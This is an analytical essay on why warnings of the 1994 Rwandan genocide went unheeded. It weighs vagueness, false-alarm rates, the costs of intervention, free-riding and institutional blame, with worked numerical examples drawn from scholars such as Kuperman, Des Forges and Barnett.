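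Human Rights Watch compiled its own list of warnings and judged them "many and convincing". It concluded that decision-makers did not know everything but knew enough to understand that disaster lay ahead. That is a fair reading of the list, but many kinds of disaster were possible, and a coup requires a different response from a genocide. Human Rights Watch also accepts that no single observer followed all the signs. Diplomats in Kigali rarely shared what they knew with the peacekeepers, and Dallaire later complained bitterly about this.

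The Belgian warning is the hardest to dismiss as too vague. Belgium asked for a specific action, a stronger UN force, and said that its soldiers might otherwise become "passive witnesses to genocide". Three days later its ambassador to the UN reported that the United States and Britain were opposed and might even withdraw the peacekeepers if there were "difficulties". This response suggests that both governments had already considered the possibility of serious trouble and did not need a clearer warning to decide.

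Vague warnings are a much weaker explanation for inaction after the killing had started. On or about 21 April, the day the Security Council voted to cut the force, two American officials told the deputy secretary of state in a memo that the peacekeepers were protecting 12,000 refugees in Kigali and that the United States should not advocate abandoning them. The danger was immediate, and the memo shows that at least one senior official had been told, before or around the time of the vote, who might die if the peacekeepers left. It does not prove that everyone understood the wider killing as genocide.

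### Reading the warnings without knowing the ending

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once we know that it happened. It can affect every step of the grading. Historians look for warnings about Rwanda because a genocide happened there, and they rarely look for equally frightening cables about countries where nothing followed. They then compare messages that were in different languages and in different governments' files. Knowing the outcome also changes how we read the words. "Catastrophic consequences" now sounds like a reference to genocide, but in early 1994 it could just as well have meant a return to civil war. Dallaire's cable became popularly known as the "genocide fax" only later.

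Statistical tests can have the same problem. The Forward's *Can New Number Crunchers Predict Upcoming Genocide* described an analysis of five decades of data in which researchers found they could have predicted the Rwandan genocide a year ahead with 95 percent certainty. But a model fitted to data that include the Rwandan genocide should predict it easily. The figure also doesn't show how many peaceful countries the model would have flagged.

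Researchers could reduce hindsight bias by removing the names and dates from the cables, mixing them with cables about other tense countries from the same months, and asking people who don't know the outcomes to pick out the places heading for mass killing. If these readers can't, the warnings were less clear than they look now. This would be hard to do well for Rwanda, because the details are so well known.

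In *Warning about War* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto studied how people try to persuade governments. They compared the United States, Britain, Germany, the UN, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe across four conflicts: Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They looked at warnings from journalists, aid workers, diplomats and intelligence analysts. Erik Dahl, a scholar of intelligence failures who reviewed the book, concluded from it that warnings are rarely as clear or numerous at the time as they later seem.

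In their book, Meyer and colleagues challenge the habit of blaming decision-makers for being unreceptive or lacking will. They argue that whether a warning persuades anyone depends on the kind of conflict, the political context, and the relationship between the person giving the warning and its recipient. The last factor fits Rwanda well. Hock distrusted Turatsinze for being a deserter, and a UN spokesman later said that officials in New York had thought Dallaire needed to be kept "on a leash".

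Distrust of the messenger is different from vagueness, although both lower p, the leader's estimate of the danger. A vaguer cable from a trusted ally might have helped more than a clearer one from the same informant. An investigator should therefore record separately whether the warning was clear and whether the recipient had reason to believe it. Violence also occurred in all four cases in *Warning about War*. These cases can show why some true warnings persuaded people and others didn't, but finding out how often sceptical officials were right would require a study of false warnings.

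### How often the alarm is false

The base rate, meaning how often mass killing happens across all countries, helps estimate how common false alarms should be. The museum and Dartmouth College run the Early Warning Project, which ranks countries each year by their risk of a new mass killing. The project counts an event as a mass killing if armed groups deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians of a particular group in their own country within a year. According to the project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), about 1.4 percent of countries have a new mass killing in a given year. The project ranked 168 countries, and in tests on past data, about two-thirds of the countries that had a new mass killing were among its top 30.

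The chance that a country in the top 30 has a new mass killing that year is therefore roughly

(168 × 0.014 × 2/3) ÷ 30 ≈ 0.05

The first two numbers give about 2.4 new mass killings a year. Two-thirds of these, or about 1.6, happen in the top 30 countries, so each of those countries has about a 5 percent chance of a new mass killing in a given year. In a typical year, 28 or 29 of the 30 will not have one. The project also says that only one or two countries a year are affected on average, and using 1.5 instead of 2.4 lowers the chance to about 3 percent.

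The ranking is still useful, because the other 138 countries share the remaining 0.8 mass killings. Each has a chance of about 0.6 percent, roughly a ninth of the risk in the top 30. But many of the countries on a list given to a president would probably not have a mass killing. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* for 2025–26 has India, Nigeria, Russia and China in the top 30. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reported that India, in fourth place, had a 7.5 percent chance over two years. The project's own estimates are thus lower than the rough figure for the top 30, which is probably a bit high.

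Better models would still raise many false alarms. Ulfelder (2011), in *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, imagined 150 countries, five of which fall into civil war each year. A model that correctly classifies 80 percent of the countries that fall into civil war and 80 percent of those that don't would flag four of the five, along with 29 peaceful countries, so only 12 percent of its alarms would be right. At 95 percent accuracy, which he did not expect to see in his lifetime, it would flag about twelve countries, seven of them wrongly. Forecasters can shorten the list by setting a higher threshold, but then they miss more of the real cases. Monnier and colleagues think governments already watch too few places, because most warning systems concentrate on about 40 fragile states.

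Forecasters do better at predicting where existing wars will be deadliest. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025) reports that the VIEWS system correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024. This is easier because a country with a major war one year often still has one the next.

The Early Warning Project's statistical ranking gives each country's probability of mass killing over two years, but it does not identify a perpetrator, a town or a response. Dallaire's informant, Turatsinze, could identify all three but could not give a probability. An analyst can combine the two kinds of warning by estimating how much more common such reports are in countries heading for mass killing than in other countries. Suppose a country starts with a 5 percent chance of mass killing, and reports like Turatsinze's are ten times as common in countries heading for one. A report then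 raises the odds from 1:19 to 10:19, which is a chance of about 34 percent. If such reports are only three times as common, the chance rises to about 14 percent.

Nobody knows the ratio of true warnings to false ones in 1994, because nobody has systematically collected the reports that came to nothing. Hock's defence was essentially that the ratio was low. He told the Belgian Senate that people regularly offered information for money or in the hope of becoming refugees. If that was his experience, his doubt was reasonable at first, but it was also a reason to check the informant's story further.

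### Triggers that nobody can predict

Political scientist Aidan Hehir thinks poor data is only part of the difficulty. In *The Viability of the "Responsibility to Prevent"* (2015), he argues that leaders usually decide on mass atrocities after a sudden shock persuades them that their group or regime is in mortal danger. In Rwanda the shock was the president's death, and in Darfur it was a rebel attack on army bases in February 2003. The UN's office for genocide prevention describes such triggers as unpredictable and accepts that many countries have most of the known risk factors without any atrocities.

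Libya is Hehir's best example. In February 2011 the International Crisis Group's monthly watch list did not mention the country, and the group issued no alert until fighting had broken out. Long-term prevention, such as better courts or fairer government, was useless by then. In Hehir's view, outsiders have the most influence just after the triggering event, while the perpetrators are still weighing the consequences. Whether outsiders use that influence depends on the interests of powerful states, above all the permanent members of the Security Council. Hehir's argument about the limits of warning therefore still depends on political will, at least in the sense of what states are prepared to support.

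His argument is persuasive against anyone who expects a forecast to give a date, but less so against warnings about preparations. Nobody could have predicted when the president's plane would be shot down, but peacekeepers had seen the hidden rifles twelve weeks earlier, and the danger from an armed militia did not depend on one trigger. Libya only partly supports his argument. Forecasters missed the crisis, but the Security Council still imposed measures within about ten days of it becoming serious, so a government doesn't always need months of warning to act.

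George and Holl also replied that useful, low-cost steps do not require high confidence. Under the decision rule, a step that costs a hundredth as much is worth taking at a hundredth of the probability, provided it would prevent the same share of deaths. Ulfelder similarly argues that imperfect forecasts are worth using if waiting is very expensive, or if prevention is fairly cheap and sometimes works, and that they can also prompt governments to plan for killings they had not expected.

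Suppose a government sends an envoy to each of the 30 countries at the top of the list every year, at a million dollars a visit. About 1.6 of those countries will have a new mass killing, so the government spends roughly 19 million dollars for each such country it reaches in time. That could easily be worth the money if envoys sometimes help, but sending a brigade to all 30 would be absurd. A high rate of false alarms is therefore a good reason not to send troops based on a ranking alone, but it doesn't justify doing nothing.

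Some of the easiest steps officials can take make the warning itself clearer. When UN officers asked Turatsinze for his lists of Tutsi, he replied, "Where is my security?" Protecting his family might have persuaded him to hand over documents that either confirmed his story or exposed him. It might also have produced nothing, since the judges later doubted that he had orders to register every Tutsi in Kigali. But when officials pass up an easy way of finding out, they are partly responsible for the vagueness that remains, and it explains less of their inaction.

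### A precise warning that many people doubted

If vagueness were the main obstacle, very precise warnings should get a quick response. The American warnings before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine were about as precise as warnings get. In early December 2021, *The Washington Post* reported an intelligence assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops early in 2022. On 18 February 2022, President Joe Biden said publicly that he was convinced Vladimir Putin had decided to invade and that Kyiv would be a target.

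The response was still slow. In January Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic, and his country declared a state of emergency only on 23 February, the day before the invasion. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, later said French analysts had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. The French could see the same troops as the Americans but disagreed about what Putin would do with them. Memories of the faulty American intelligence on Iraq in 2003 probably made the warnings easier to doubt.

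So a precise warning does not guarantee that people will believe it or act on it promptly. The Ukrainian case is poor evidence of indifference, though, because Zelensky cared what happened to Ukraine. The United States and Britain also acted to some extent, sending anti-tank weapons in the weeks before the attack.

Warning of an invasion also differs from warning of an atrocity. Russia had to move a huge army to the border, where commercial satellites photographed it for months, and one man would give the order. People preparing a massacre may need only a militia, some lists and a radio station, and they can hide most of this from outsiders. The Rwandan rifles that Turatsinze showed to a peacekeeper were in canvas bags inside a party office. Atrocity warnings will seldom be as precise as the ones about Ukraine, so we cannot learn from that case how governments would respond to atrocity warnings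 that were equally precise.

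## Working out what action would have cost and achieved

Even a clear warning may go unheeded if leaders have no good way to respond, and leaders tend to give this explanation themselves. A 2019 essay in The American Interest pointed out that officials who oppose an intervention are unlikely to say they don't care about the victims, and will instead argue that the burden would be too great. Their claims are therefore weak evidence, and an investigator needs independent estimates of that burden.

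The investigator should start by listing the options open at the time, including small ones and leaving existing troops in place. The investigator should then estimate how much money each option would have required, how many soldiers might have died, how soon it could have started, how likely it was to work and what harm it might have done. These estimates give e and C in the decision rule. A later start lowers e because more people die before help arrives.

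The rule uses the leaders' own estimates, so a scholar's later calculation can't explain why they held back, even if it shows that they were right to.

### How many people troops could have saved in Rwanda

Roméo Dallaire, the UN commander, said that with about 5,000 troops and the right mandate he could have prevented most of the killing. A panel of senior officers met at Georgetown University in January 1997 to assess his claim. *Preventing Genocide* (Feil 1998), a US Army colonel's report on the panel's results, concluded that 5,000 well-equipped troops, mostly from one country, could have changed the outcome if they had arrived between 7 and 21 April 1994.

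In Dallaire's plan, two battalions would fly into Kigali and secure the city while specialists silenced the extremist radio stations. Three more battalions would move through the east, north and west, and the force would then turn south. He expected only scattered resistance, because nobody had opposed the European troops who came to evacuate foreigners in April.

Several panel members thought this was too gradual. They wanted the whole force to land at once with orders to stop all violence, including the advance of the rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front. Soldiers would struggle to tell genocide from civil war, and a force that stopped only the genocide would look like an ally of the rebels, who were winning and might not halt their advance. Feil accepted that the operation carried significant risk. It would also have needed help from the United States, because few other countries could have managed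 the 90 to 100 long-range transport flights.

The political scientist Alan Kuperman challenged these conclusions in 2000 and again in his book *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* (2001). He argued in the book that troops sent as soon as Western leaders knew of a nationwide genocide would have saved at most a quarter of the 500,000 Tutsi who died. His death toll is lower than the usual 800,000, partly because he counts only Tutsi and starts from a smaller estimate of how many lived in Rwanda.

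He estimates that President Clinton could not have known before about 20 April. Until then, most reports described a civil war centred on Kigali, and press estimates of the dead had stayed at around 20,000 for a week. But the killing had begun in most of the country within a day of the Rwandan president's death. By 21 April, when Feil's two-week window closed, perhaps 250,000 Tutsi were dead, half the eventual total.

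Kuperman also thought the troops would have arrived slowly. A force large enough to police the capital, separate the armies and protect people in the countryside would have weighed about 26,550 tons with its helicopters and vehicles. Rwanda has no coast and few good airfields, so he assumed that aircraft could deliver 800 tons a day at best. The airlift alone would have taken 33 days, although the first units could have started work much sooner. He compared three kinds of American intervention, each ordered around 20 April:

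| Intervention | When large-scale killing would have ended | Tutsi saved |
|---|---|---|
| About 15,000 troops across the country | 15 to 25 May | 125,000 |
| 6,000 troops, avoiding areas of combat | 11 May, in the south and west only | 100,000 |
| Air power without ground troops | No date given | 75,000 |

The last figure is much less certain than the others because Kuperman got it by assuming that air patrols could have prevented half of the 150,000 killings after late April.

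Alison Des Forges, the Human Rights Watch researcher whom Anthony Lake had told to make more noise, disputed nearly all of this in *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda* (2000). She argued that American officials knew within two days that extremists with a genocidal agenda were seizing power. A State Department briefing on 8 April showed that they also knew soldiers were killing Tutsi, both in the capital and elsewhere. She thought that Kuperman had exaggerated the speed of the slaughter, and that the peacekeepers and about 1,000 French and Belgian evacuation troops could have deterred the killers if they had acted promptly, without waiting for an American division.

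In his rejoinder, Kuperman pointed out that Des Forges's own newspaper article of 17 April 1994 had not raised the possibility of genocide. He also quoted her 1999 book, which put the dead after two weeks in the "hundreds of thousands". His argument about speed is stronger than hers, but on the date she makes a good point that a president doesn't need proof of a nationwide genocide before responding to a massacre.

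The date matters less than the debate about it suggests. On Kuperman's timetable, if Clinton had ordered the largest force on 8 April, it would have stopped the mass killing between about 3 and 13 May. By Kuperman's count, some 350,000 Tutsi were dead by late April, so the force could have saved at most the 150,000 who died later. That is only 25,000 more than if Clinton had given the order on 20 April.

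The estimates differ mainly because Feil and Des Forges think the killers would have backed down early, while Kuperman thinks troops would have had to reach them to stop them. One member of Feil's panel who had been in Rwanda believed the genocide began in earnest only when the extremists sensed that the world would do nothing. Des Forges added that angry phone calls from foreign governments had twice stopped attacks on hundreds of Tutsi at a hotel in Kigali. Kuperman replied that the organisers were already guilty of genocide and had little to gain by stopping halfway. He thought announcing an intervention would have made them speed up the killing, as the militias did when the rebels approached.

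Nobody can now settle what an intervention would have achieved. Kuperman observed that the killers usually avoided large massacres where foreigners were watching. He thought they did so to avoid provoking an intervention, and would have lost that motive once one was on its way. If he was right, a small force that arrived quickly might have protected the places it reached but sped up the killing elsewhere. Feil's claim that 5,000 troops could have kept the violence from spreading to the countryside looks too optimistic, because the violence had already reached much of it.

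Even so, Kuperman's sceptical figures are a poor defence of doing nothing. He estimated that 6,000 troops would have saved 100,000 people. If the operation had cost a billion dollars, that would be 10,000 dollars a life. He accepted that his findings did not justify inaction, and said his article never suggested that failing to save everyone "exempts us from making the effort".

The argument that intervention would have demanded too much therefore has to rest on officials' fears in April 1994, especially their real fear of American deaths like those in Somalia. But if estimates like Kuperman's had deterred them, the records should contain plans for a rescue force, with numbers of troops and flights, that someone examined and rejected. The cabinet never met on Rwanda, so it is unlikely to have rejected an intervention because the airlift would take 33 days.

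Kuperman is the best-known critic of the claim that troops could have stopped the Rwandan genocide, but he thought earlier reinforcements would have had a good chance of averting it altogether. The proposal, which Belgium supported, was to send about 3,500 more well-equipped troops to Kigali early in 1994, with authority to seize weapons. The United States and Britain blocked it, citing the expense and the danger to peacekeepers, and Kuperman blames that decision on a lack of will. However, the warnings in February were conditional, so the number of lives the troops could have been expected to save was smaller than it looks now.

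### The cheap options

Measures that demand little and have a reasonable chance of helping are the best test of the cost account. In April 1994, the least demanding option was probably to keep the peacekeepers who were already in Rwanda. Even after the force had shrunk to about 450, it gave significant protection to thousands of people in and around the capital, according to Feil. The countries that supplied the troops would have been leaving them in real danger, as the murder of ten Belgian peacekeepers had shown. The United States had no soldiers in the force, so the main drawback for Washington was the risk of having to rescue it.

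The proposal to jam the hate radio is a closer test, because officials wrote down their reasons. Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines urged Hutu to join the killing and often broadcast the names and whereabouts of people to kill. Human rights groups and members of Congress wanted the United States to jam it. In late April the White House asked the Pentagon to look into jamming, and Frank Wisner, the Pentagon's head of policy, replied to Lake on 5 May in a memo, *Rwanda* (Wisner 1994).

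The Department of Defense's *DoD Support for Humanitarian Efforts in Rwanda* summarises the objections to jamming. No ground station outside Rwanda could do it, so the only option was an Air National Guard aircraft called Commando Solo. It would cost about 8,500 dollars an hour, had little protection against attack and needed a fairly secure area to fly in. The Pentagon expected jamming to have limited effect and considered it "legally contentious". Samantha Power reported that State Department lawyers had also advised against it, citing international broadcasting agreements and the American commitment to free speech.

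The objection about money is weak. Flying the aircraft around the clock from 5 May until the rebels took Kigali on 4 July would have cost about 12 million dollars. By Kuperman's figures, at least 125,000 Tutsi died after 5 May. If jamming had prevented one in a hundred of those deaths, the flying would have cost less than 10,000 dollars for each life saved. This estimate leaves out support aircraft, the danger to the crew and the possible loss of the plane, which The Independent's *America 'in touch with genocide suspect' as UN force left Rwanda* valued at 70 million dollars. Including them would not change this conclusion much unless an attack was likely.

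A better question is whether jamming the radio station would have worked. Kuperman doubted it, because the organisers also had a military communications network and many Hutu joined in out of fear of local officials. Des Forges answered that the military network could not reach civilians. On one day in mid-May, when a senior UN official was visiting, the station appealed for an end to the killing, and human rights organisations noticed a marked drop in deaths. This suggests that the broadcasts influenced the killing, but the organisers may have ordered a pause for the visit and used the radio only to announce it.

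The legal objection was also genuine, though a determined official could have asked the Security Council to authorise the jamming. George Moose, the State Department's senior official for Africa, gave Congress a different explanation. He said the United States would probably have gone ahead with the jamming, but had learned that the rebels had shelled the station. The station was in fact broadcasting until July.

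The records suggest that officials who doubted jamming would work did not look very hard for a way around the difficulties. Lake's question about jamming is slight evidence against pure indifference. It would be stronger evidence if, after the Pentagon said no, officials had proposed another way to silence the station or answer its broadcasts. A test of the political-will explanation should include a search for such a proposal, because people who badly want a result usually try a second method when the first one fails.

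### Paying now or paying later

Campaigners often argue that governments should act early because prevention is cheap. In *Alchemy for a New World Order*, Stedman (1995) thought they were overselling prevention. Diplomats who want to resolve a long conflict may have to take sides and force powerful people to make concessions. If they only want to keep it from turning violent, they may have to give up on justice and defer to whoever is strongest. Prevention can also conflict with a government's other interests, and the expense of sending an envoy includes none of these drawbacks.

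Bruce Jentleson accepted in 1996 that the criticism of overselling prevention was fair, but thought dismissing prevention would be just as much of a mistake. His main reply was that waiting also has costs. *Coercive Prevention* (Jentleson 2000) cites estimates of what several conflicts cost outside powers and what prevention would have cost them. For Macedonia, where prevention worked, the conflict figure is an estimate of what a medium-intensity war would have cost. The last column divides the cost of prevention by the cost of the conflict.

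| Country | Prevention (billions of dollars) | Conflict (billions of dollars) | Chance of averting a war needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 33.3 | 53.7 | 62% |
| Haiti | 2.3 | 5.0 | 46% |
| Somalia | 1.5 | 7.3 | 21% |
| Macedonia | 0.3 | 15.0 | 2% |

Prevention looks cheaper in every row, but governments must pay for it without knowing whether a war is coming or whether their efforts will stop it. In Bosnia, prevention would have saved outsiders money only if it had at least a 62 percent chance of averting a war that would otherwise have happened. The small force in Macedonia needed only a 2 percent chance. Jentleson's figures therefore strongly support small early missions but give much weaker support to large ones, at least until we count the lives saved.

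The comparison also assumes that outsiders will eventually get involved. A government that is sure it can stay out of a war expects to save nothing by preventing it. Jentleson thought such governments were usually wrong, because wars spread and refugees flee.

He also wrote that lack of political will was a "largely true" explanation of why governments fail to prevent conflicts. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that they overestimate the cost of acting early compared with acting late, because overestimating C is a different problem from having a low v.

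Leaders may also put off paying for prevention because people dislike certain losses so much that they will risk larger ones to avoid them. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, applied this finding from research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Suppose a minister can spend $10 million now or accept a one-in-ten chance of losing $150 million later. The gamble costs $15 million on average, but many people would take it because they might end up paying nothing. Preventive action usually involves a similar choice between a definite expense today and the risk of a disaster that may never come.

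A minister who takes the gamble lacks political will in the loose sense of the phrase, but may care a great deal about the victims and still be reluctant to accept a sure loss. One way to test this is to describe the same choice differently. Woocher suggests presenting prevention as an investment, or as a way to protect what the government has already spent in the country, though he admits that this uses one bias to fight another. If the minister then agrees to act, the presentation was the obstacle rather than a lack of concern.

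Another bias he describes is closer to indifference. In one set of experiments, people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil as to save 2 million. A leader who responds this way values each life less as the death toll rises, which amounts to a low v even if the leader is sincerely upset.

Laboratory findings may not transfer well to governments. In an experiment, the person who refuses the sure loss also risks the bigger one, but when a president decides not to prevent a massacre abroad, other people bear most of the loss. Some leaders may not count those deaths as their own loss, and different wording won't change that.

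### When every government waits for another

A group of governments can fail to prevent an atrocity that all of them want to prevent. For example, five states near a country at risk might be able to prevent the killing with a mission that costs 100 million dollars. Each state would gain the equivalent of 40 million from fewer refugees, steadier trade and the survival of its neighbours. Together they would gain 200 million, twice the cost, but a state that paid for the mission alone would lose 60 million.

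No state will pay for the mission alone, because it would spend 100 million to gain 40 million. If all five share the bill, each pays 20 million and has a net gain of 20 million. But if four pay without the fifth, the fifth gains 40 million and pays nothing, which economists call free-riding. Each government therefore has a reason to hold back and hope the others pay. If three do so, the remaining two would have to pay 50 million each, which is more than they would gain, so the mission does not go ahead.

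Each of the five governments would have paid 20 million dollars if it had been sure the others would pay too, so an observer would be wrong to conclude that none of them cared. Shaming them would work only if it made one government willing to pay nearly the whole bill. It would be easier to ask each to sign a pledge that takes effect only if the rest sign too.

The Security Council voted on 17 May 1994 for a larger force in Rwanda, but over the next month the UN failed to obtain any substantial contribution of troops or equipment. Free-riding may explain this, but so may indifference. To tell them apart, an investigator can look for conditional offers, such as a government promising soldiers if another would fly them in. A government that wanted the mission but didn't want to supply it alone had good reason to make such an offer.

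Feil's solution was a "lead country", a major power that takes charge and supplies a large share of the resources. This works when one state values the result enough to bear most of the burden. He conceded that it leaves places like Rwanda without a lead country, because somebody first has to persuade a powerful country to volunteer.

### When outside involvement does harm

Some critics think outsiders had already done too much in Rwanda, or had done the wrong things. The political scientist Anjali Dayal, writing for War on the Rocks, argued that the demand to "do something" overlooks the years of diplomacy before the genocide, when American and French teams helped to negotiate the Arusha Accords. An American diplomat similarly wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2019) that outsiders had used every instrument of peacemaking there.

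The accords promised demobilised soldiers pensions and retraining that neither side could afford. The World Bank and a UN agency then had to find the money and couldn't. Rumours of demobilisation had set off deadly mutinies as early as 1992. Officials had decided that the problem in Rwanda was how to carry out a peace agreement, and they kept working on that while evidence of a different problem piled up. Dayal calls this a failure of policy selection. More political will would not have fixed it, and might have led officials to work harder on the wrong task.

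Kuperman also argued that Western governments had put Rwanda's rulers under heavy pressure to give up power without sending a force strong enough to control how they might respond, and that the extremists, facing the loss of everything, chose mass murder. He would have offered gradual reform and a comfortable retirement for departing leaders. He also warned that weaker groups may start fights they can't win if they expect foreigners to rescue them. Des Forges objected that Tutsi civilians had not started a fight, and that the weaker side in Rwanda's war was the government committing the genocide.

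If these critics are right, the decision rule needs another term for the deaths an action might cause. A plan with an even chance of saving 10,000 people and an even chance of getting 8,000 others killed saves 1,000 on average, and a cautious leader could reasonably refuse it. It is much harder to say whether the Arusha process did more harm than good. Without it the war might have gone on, and Rwandans had already massacred about 2,000 Tutsi civilians between 1990 and early 1994. Foreign pressure didn't force the extremists to kill anyone, though it may have made them desperate.

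This criticism also applies mainly to the period before 6 April 1994. Dayal thinks that armed intervention during the genocide would have been relatively easy, and that powerful governments chose to do nothing. By then the peace agreement had collapsed, so fear of upsetting it was no longer a reason to leave the Tutsi unprotected.

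## Checking whether officials were punished more for acting than for waiting

Officials who handle warnings weigh their own careers as well as a country's interests. On the institution account, an organisation may fail to act even though many of its members want to, because each thinks they would be blamed more for a failed operation or a false alarm than for a disaster nobody expected them to stop.

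### One official's choice

Suppose an official has to decide whether peacekeepers may raid a hidden arms store. The official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its owners are planning an atrocity that would kill 100,000 people. A raid would prevent a quarter of those deaths, but 100 people would die in the fighting it set off. The table shows the deaths and, on a scale from 0 to 10, the blame the official would get.

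| Choice | Deaths if an atrocity is planned | Deaths if none is planned | Blame if an atrocity is planned | Blame if none is planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid | 75,100 | 100 | 4 | 8 |
| Wait | 100,000 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Waiting leads to 20,000 deaths on average and the raid to 15,100, so the raid saves an average of 4,900 lives. But the official's average blame is 7.2 for the raid (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 8) and only 0.6 for waiting (0.2 × 3). Waiting attracts little blame because many other people also failed to stop the atrocity, whereas the official's name is on the order for the raid.

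With these numbers, a clearer warning would not help. Even an official who was certain that an atrocity was coming would get slightly less blame for waiting than for a raid that started a fight and left most of the victims to die. Punishing waiting more harshly would not be enough either. Raising that blame from 3 to 10 brings the average for waiting to only 2, because four times out of five there is no atrocity. If the organisation also cut the blame for a false alarm from 8 to 1, the average for the raid would fall to 1.6, and the official would get less blame for acting than for waiting. An organisation that wants early action therefore has to reduce the blame for false alarms as well as punish failures to act.

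An official who believed these figures and still waited would be giving up 4,900 lives to avoid blame, which sounds a lot like indifference. But officials seldom decide alone. If speaking up has a 1 in 100 chance of changing the decision, it saves 49 lives on average, and the official may get a reputation for panicking anyway. Because 49 lives is still a lot to give up, the institution account is easier to believe if officials also come to think that waiting is right, which is roughly what Michael Barnett thinks happened at the UN.

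### Why headquarters refused the raid

Barnett, in *Eyewitness to a Genocide* (2002), argues that the UN's indifference to Rwanda came from reasoned choices with moral considerations behind them, rather than from incompetence or cynicism. He explained how this worked when introducing Power's 2002 talk and answering questions afterward. In the early 1990s the UN took on more missions than it could do well, so officials adopted rules about when peacekeeping was appropriate. One rule was that there had to be a peace to keep. Barnett's boss at the US mission described the problem with this as "If you really need us, we won't be there."

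The rules were meant to ration effort, but Barnett thinks they also shaped officials' sense of whose suffering they were responsible for. An official who rejected intervention in Rwanda could feel that they were applying a sound principle. If he is right, officials did not have to calculate how much blame they would get, because fear of failure within the organisation had already shaped the rules they believed in.

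The UN's refusal to approve a raid on arms caches in Kigali in January 1994 shows both fear of the consequences of acting and the limits set by the mandate. Roméo Dallaire told UN headquarters in New York that he planned the raid, and Iqbal Riza, deputy to peacekeeping chief Kofi Annan, replied. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Genocide Fax*, Riza first told Dallaire to do nothing until he had clear guidance. A day later he wrote that the raid was beyond the force's mandate and that Dallaire should avoid anything that "might lead to the use of force and unanticipated repercussions". Dallaire was to take the information to Rwanda's president instead.

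Riza later explained in a television interview, Frontline's *Iqbal Riza*, "We said, 'Not Somalia, again.'" Twenty-four Pakistani peacekeepers had died in Somalia a few months before the 18 Americans, in what Riza considered similar operations, and the mission there had collapsed. He didn't want to lose the Rwandan mission the same way. He also pointed out that the UN borrows its troops from governments for the tasks in the mandate. The soldiers in Somalia had died acting within their mandate, but if borrowed soldiers had died on a raid that the Security Council never authorised, Riza could have said very little in his own defence.

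The mandate was less clear than he suggested. On 31 January Dallaire sent New York a long memorandum citing a clause of the Arusha Accords that allowed peacekeepers to help recover illegal weapons from civilians. Headquarters replied that the force could only monitor. By mid-February, according to a cable Riza read out in the interview, the Rwandan government itself was asking the peacekeepers to help it search for weapons. Riza said headquarters could not permit that either, because the government's forces were many times larger than the UN's and still couldn't do the job.

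If the mandate had been the only obstacle, the government's request should have mostly removed it, so the danger probably mattered more than the law. But fear for a small, lightly armed force fits the cost account, and only the fear of having to answer for its deaths fits the institution account. Riza's explanation includes both fears. As with the radio jamming, an investigator could ask whether anyone looked for another way to do the job, such as joint searches or a request to the Council for more troops. Officials worried about the soldiers would have a reason to look for alternatives, while those worried mostly about blame may prefer that the question never comes up.

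It is easier to establish what happened to the people who waited. The refusal evidently didn't end the career of either Annan, who later became Secretary-General, or Riza, who became his chief of staff. This doesn't show that anyone rewarded them for the refusal, and Riza had to defend it in public years later, when he said he regretted it.

Caution can also affect what decision-makers are told. On 8 April the mission in Kigali reported a ruthless campaign of ethnic cleansing and terror. Riza, who briefed the Security Council, could find no sign that he had passed this on, and the Czech ambassador complained that the Secretariat knew much more than it was telling members. The Strategy Bridge's *The Twilight Between Knowing and Not Knowing* argues that by obscuring the facts, the UN bureaucracy made it less likely that it would have to respond, which would be the most troubling form of the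 institution account. Riza said that, apart from the phrase about ethnic cleansing and terror, the reports from Kigali described a broken ceasefire. This is plausible, since senior officials in Washington were also describing the killing as a civil war.

### How the UN handles warnings

Barnett studied one disaster, and a single case can't show whether the UN's ordinary procedures discourage early action. Campbell and Meier examined those procedures in *Deciding to Prevent Violent Conflict* (2007). They traced the UN's early-warning units from 1987 onwards, then studied how three committees in the Secretariat reached decisions and whether a warning could influence them. They interpreted their findings using theories of decision-making and comments from UN staff.

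Former employees of the first unit, the Office for Research and the Collection of Information, described colleagues competing for promotion, and alleged that people around the Secretary-General threw away its reports to protect their own status. Boutros Boutros-Ghali closed the office in 1992, so the UN had no such unit when Dallaire's cable arrived.

The Executive Committee on Peace and Security had 21 members and worked by consensus, and staff said its recommendations were often watered down before they reached the Secretary-General. The Framework Team, an informal group for early warning, began as a few people who met and took decisions themselves, but it became less able to act as it grew to 23 organisations. Agencies rarely sent anyone senior, and nobody had to answer for promises made at the meetings. The team did have some successes, including prevention programmes in Ghana and Guyana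 and an envoy to the Central African Republic.

The Secretary-General's Policy Committee, founded in 2005, fixed several of these problems. It had ten members and a clear leader, and it reached a decision on everything it discussed. But these better procedures did not make anyone keen to take on a new problem early. The committee mostly discussed crises that were already on the agenda, because the Secretariat felt it had enough to deal with.

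Campbell and Meier conclude that bureaucracies offer few rewards for the risks that early warnings require officials to take. They define a lack of political will as unwillingness to use political influence to push for action, and treat it as a symptom of personal, professional and political pressures. Their account describes well how a warning can get lost among well-meaning people, but it is weaker as a test because they did not count how many warnings each committee received or acted on. They also have no records of what happened to officials who raised false alarms, so their claim about rewards rests on theory and what staff told them.

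Call and Campbell (2018), in *Is Prevention the Answer?*, explain why such decisions would be hard even in a better-run organisation. Busy officials deal with whatever has a deadline, and prevention rarely has one. The expense comes immediately, while success is invisible because the atrocity doesn't happen. In the table, a raid that stopped the whole atrocity would look just like a raid on people who had planned nothing, so the official might get 8 points of blame despite having succeeded.

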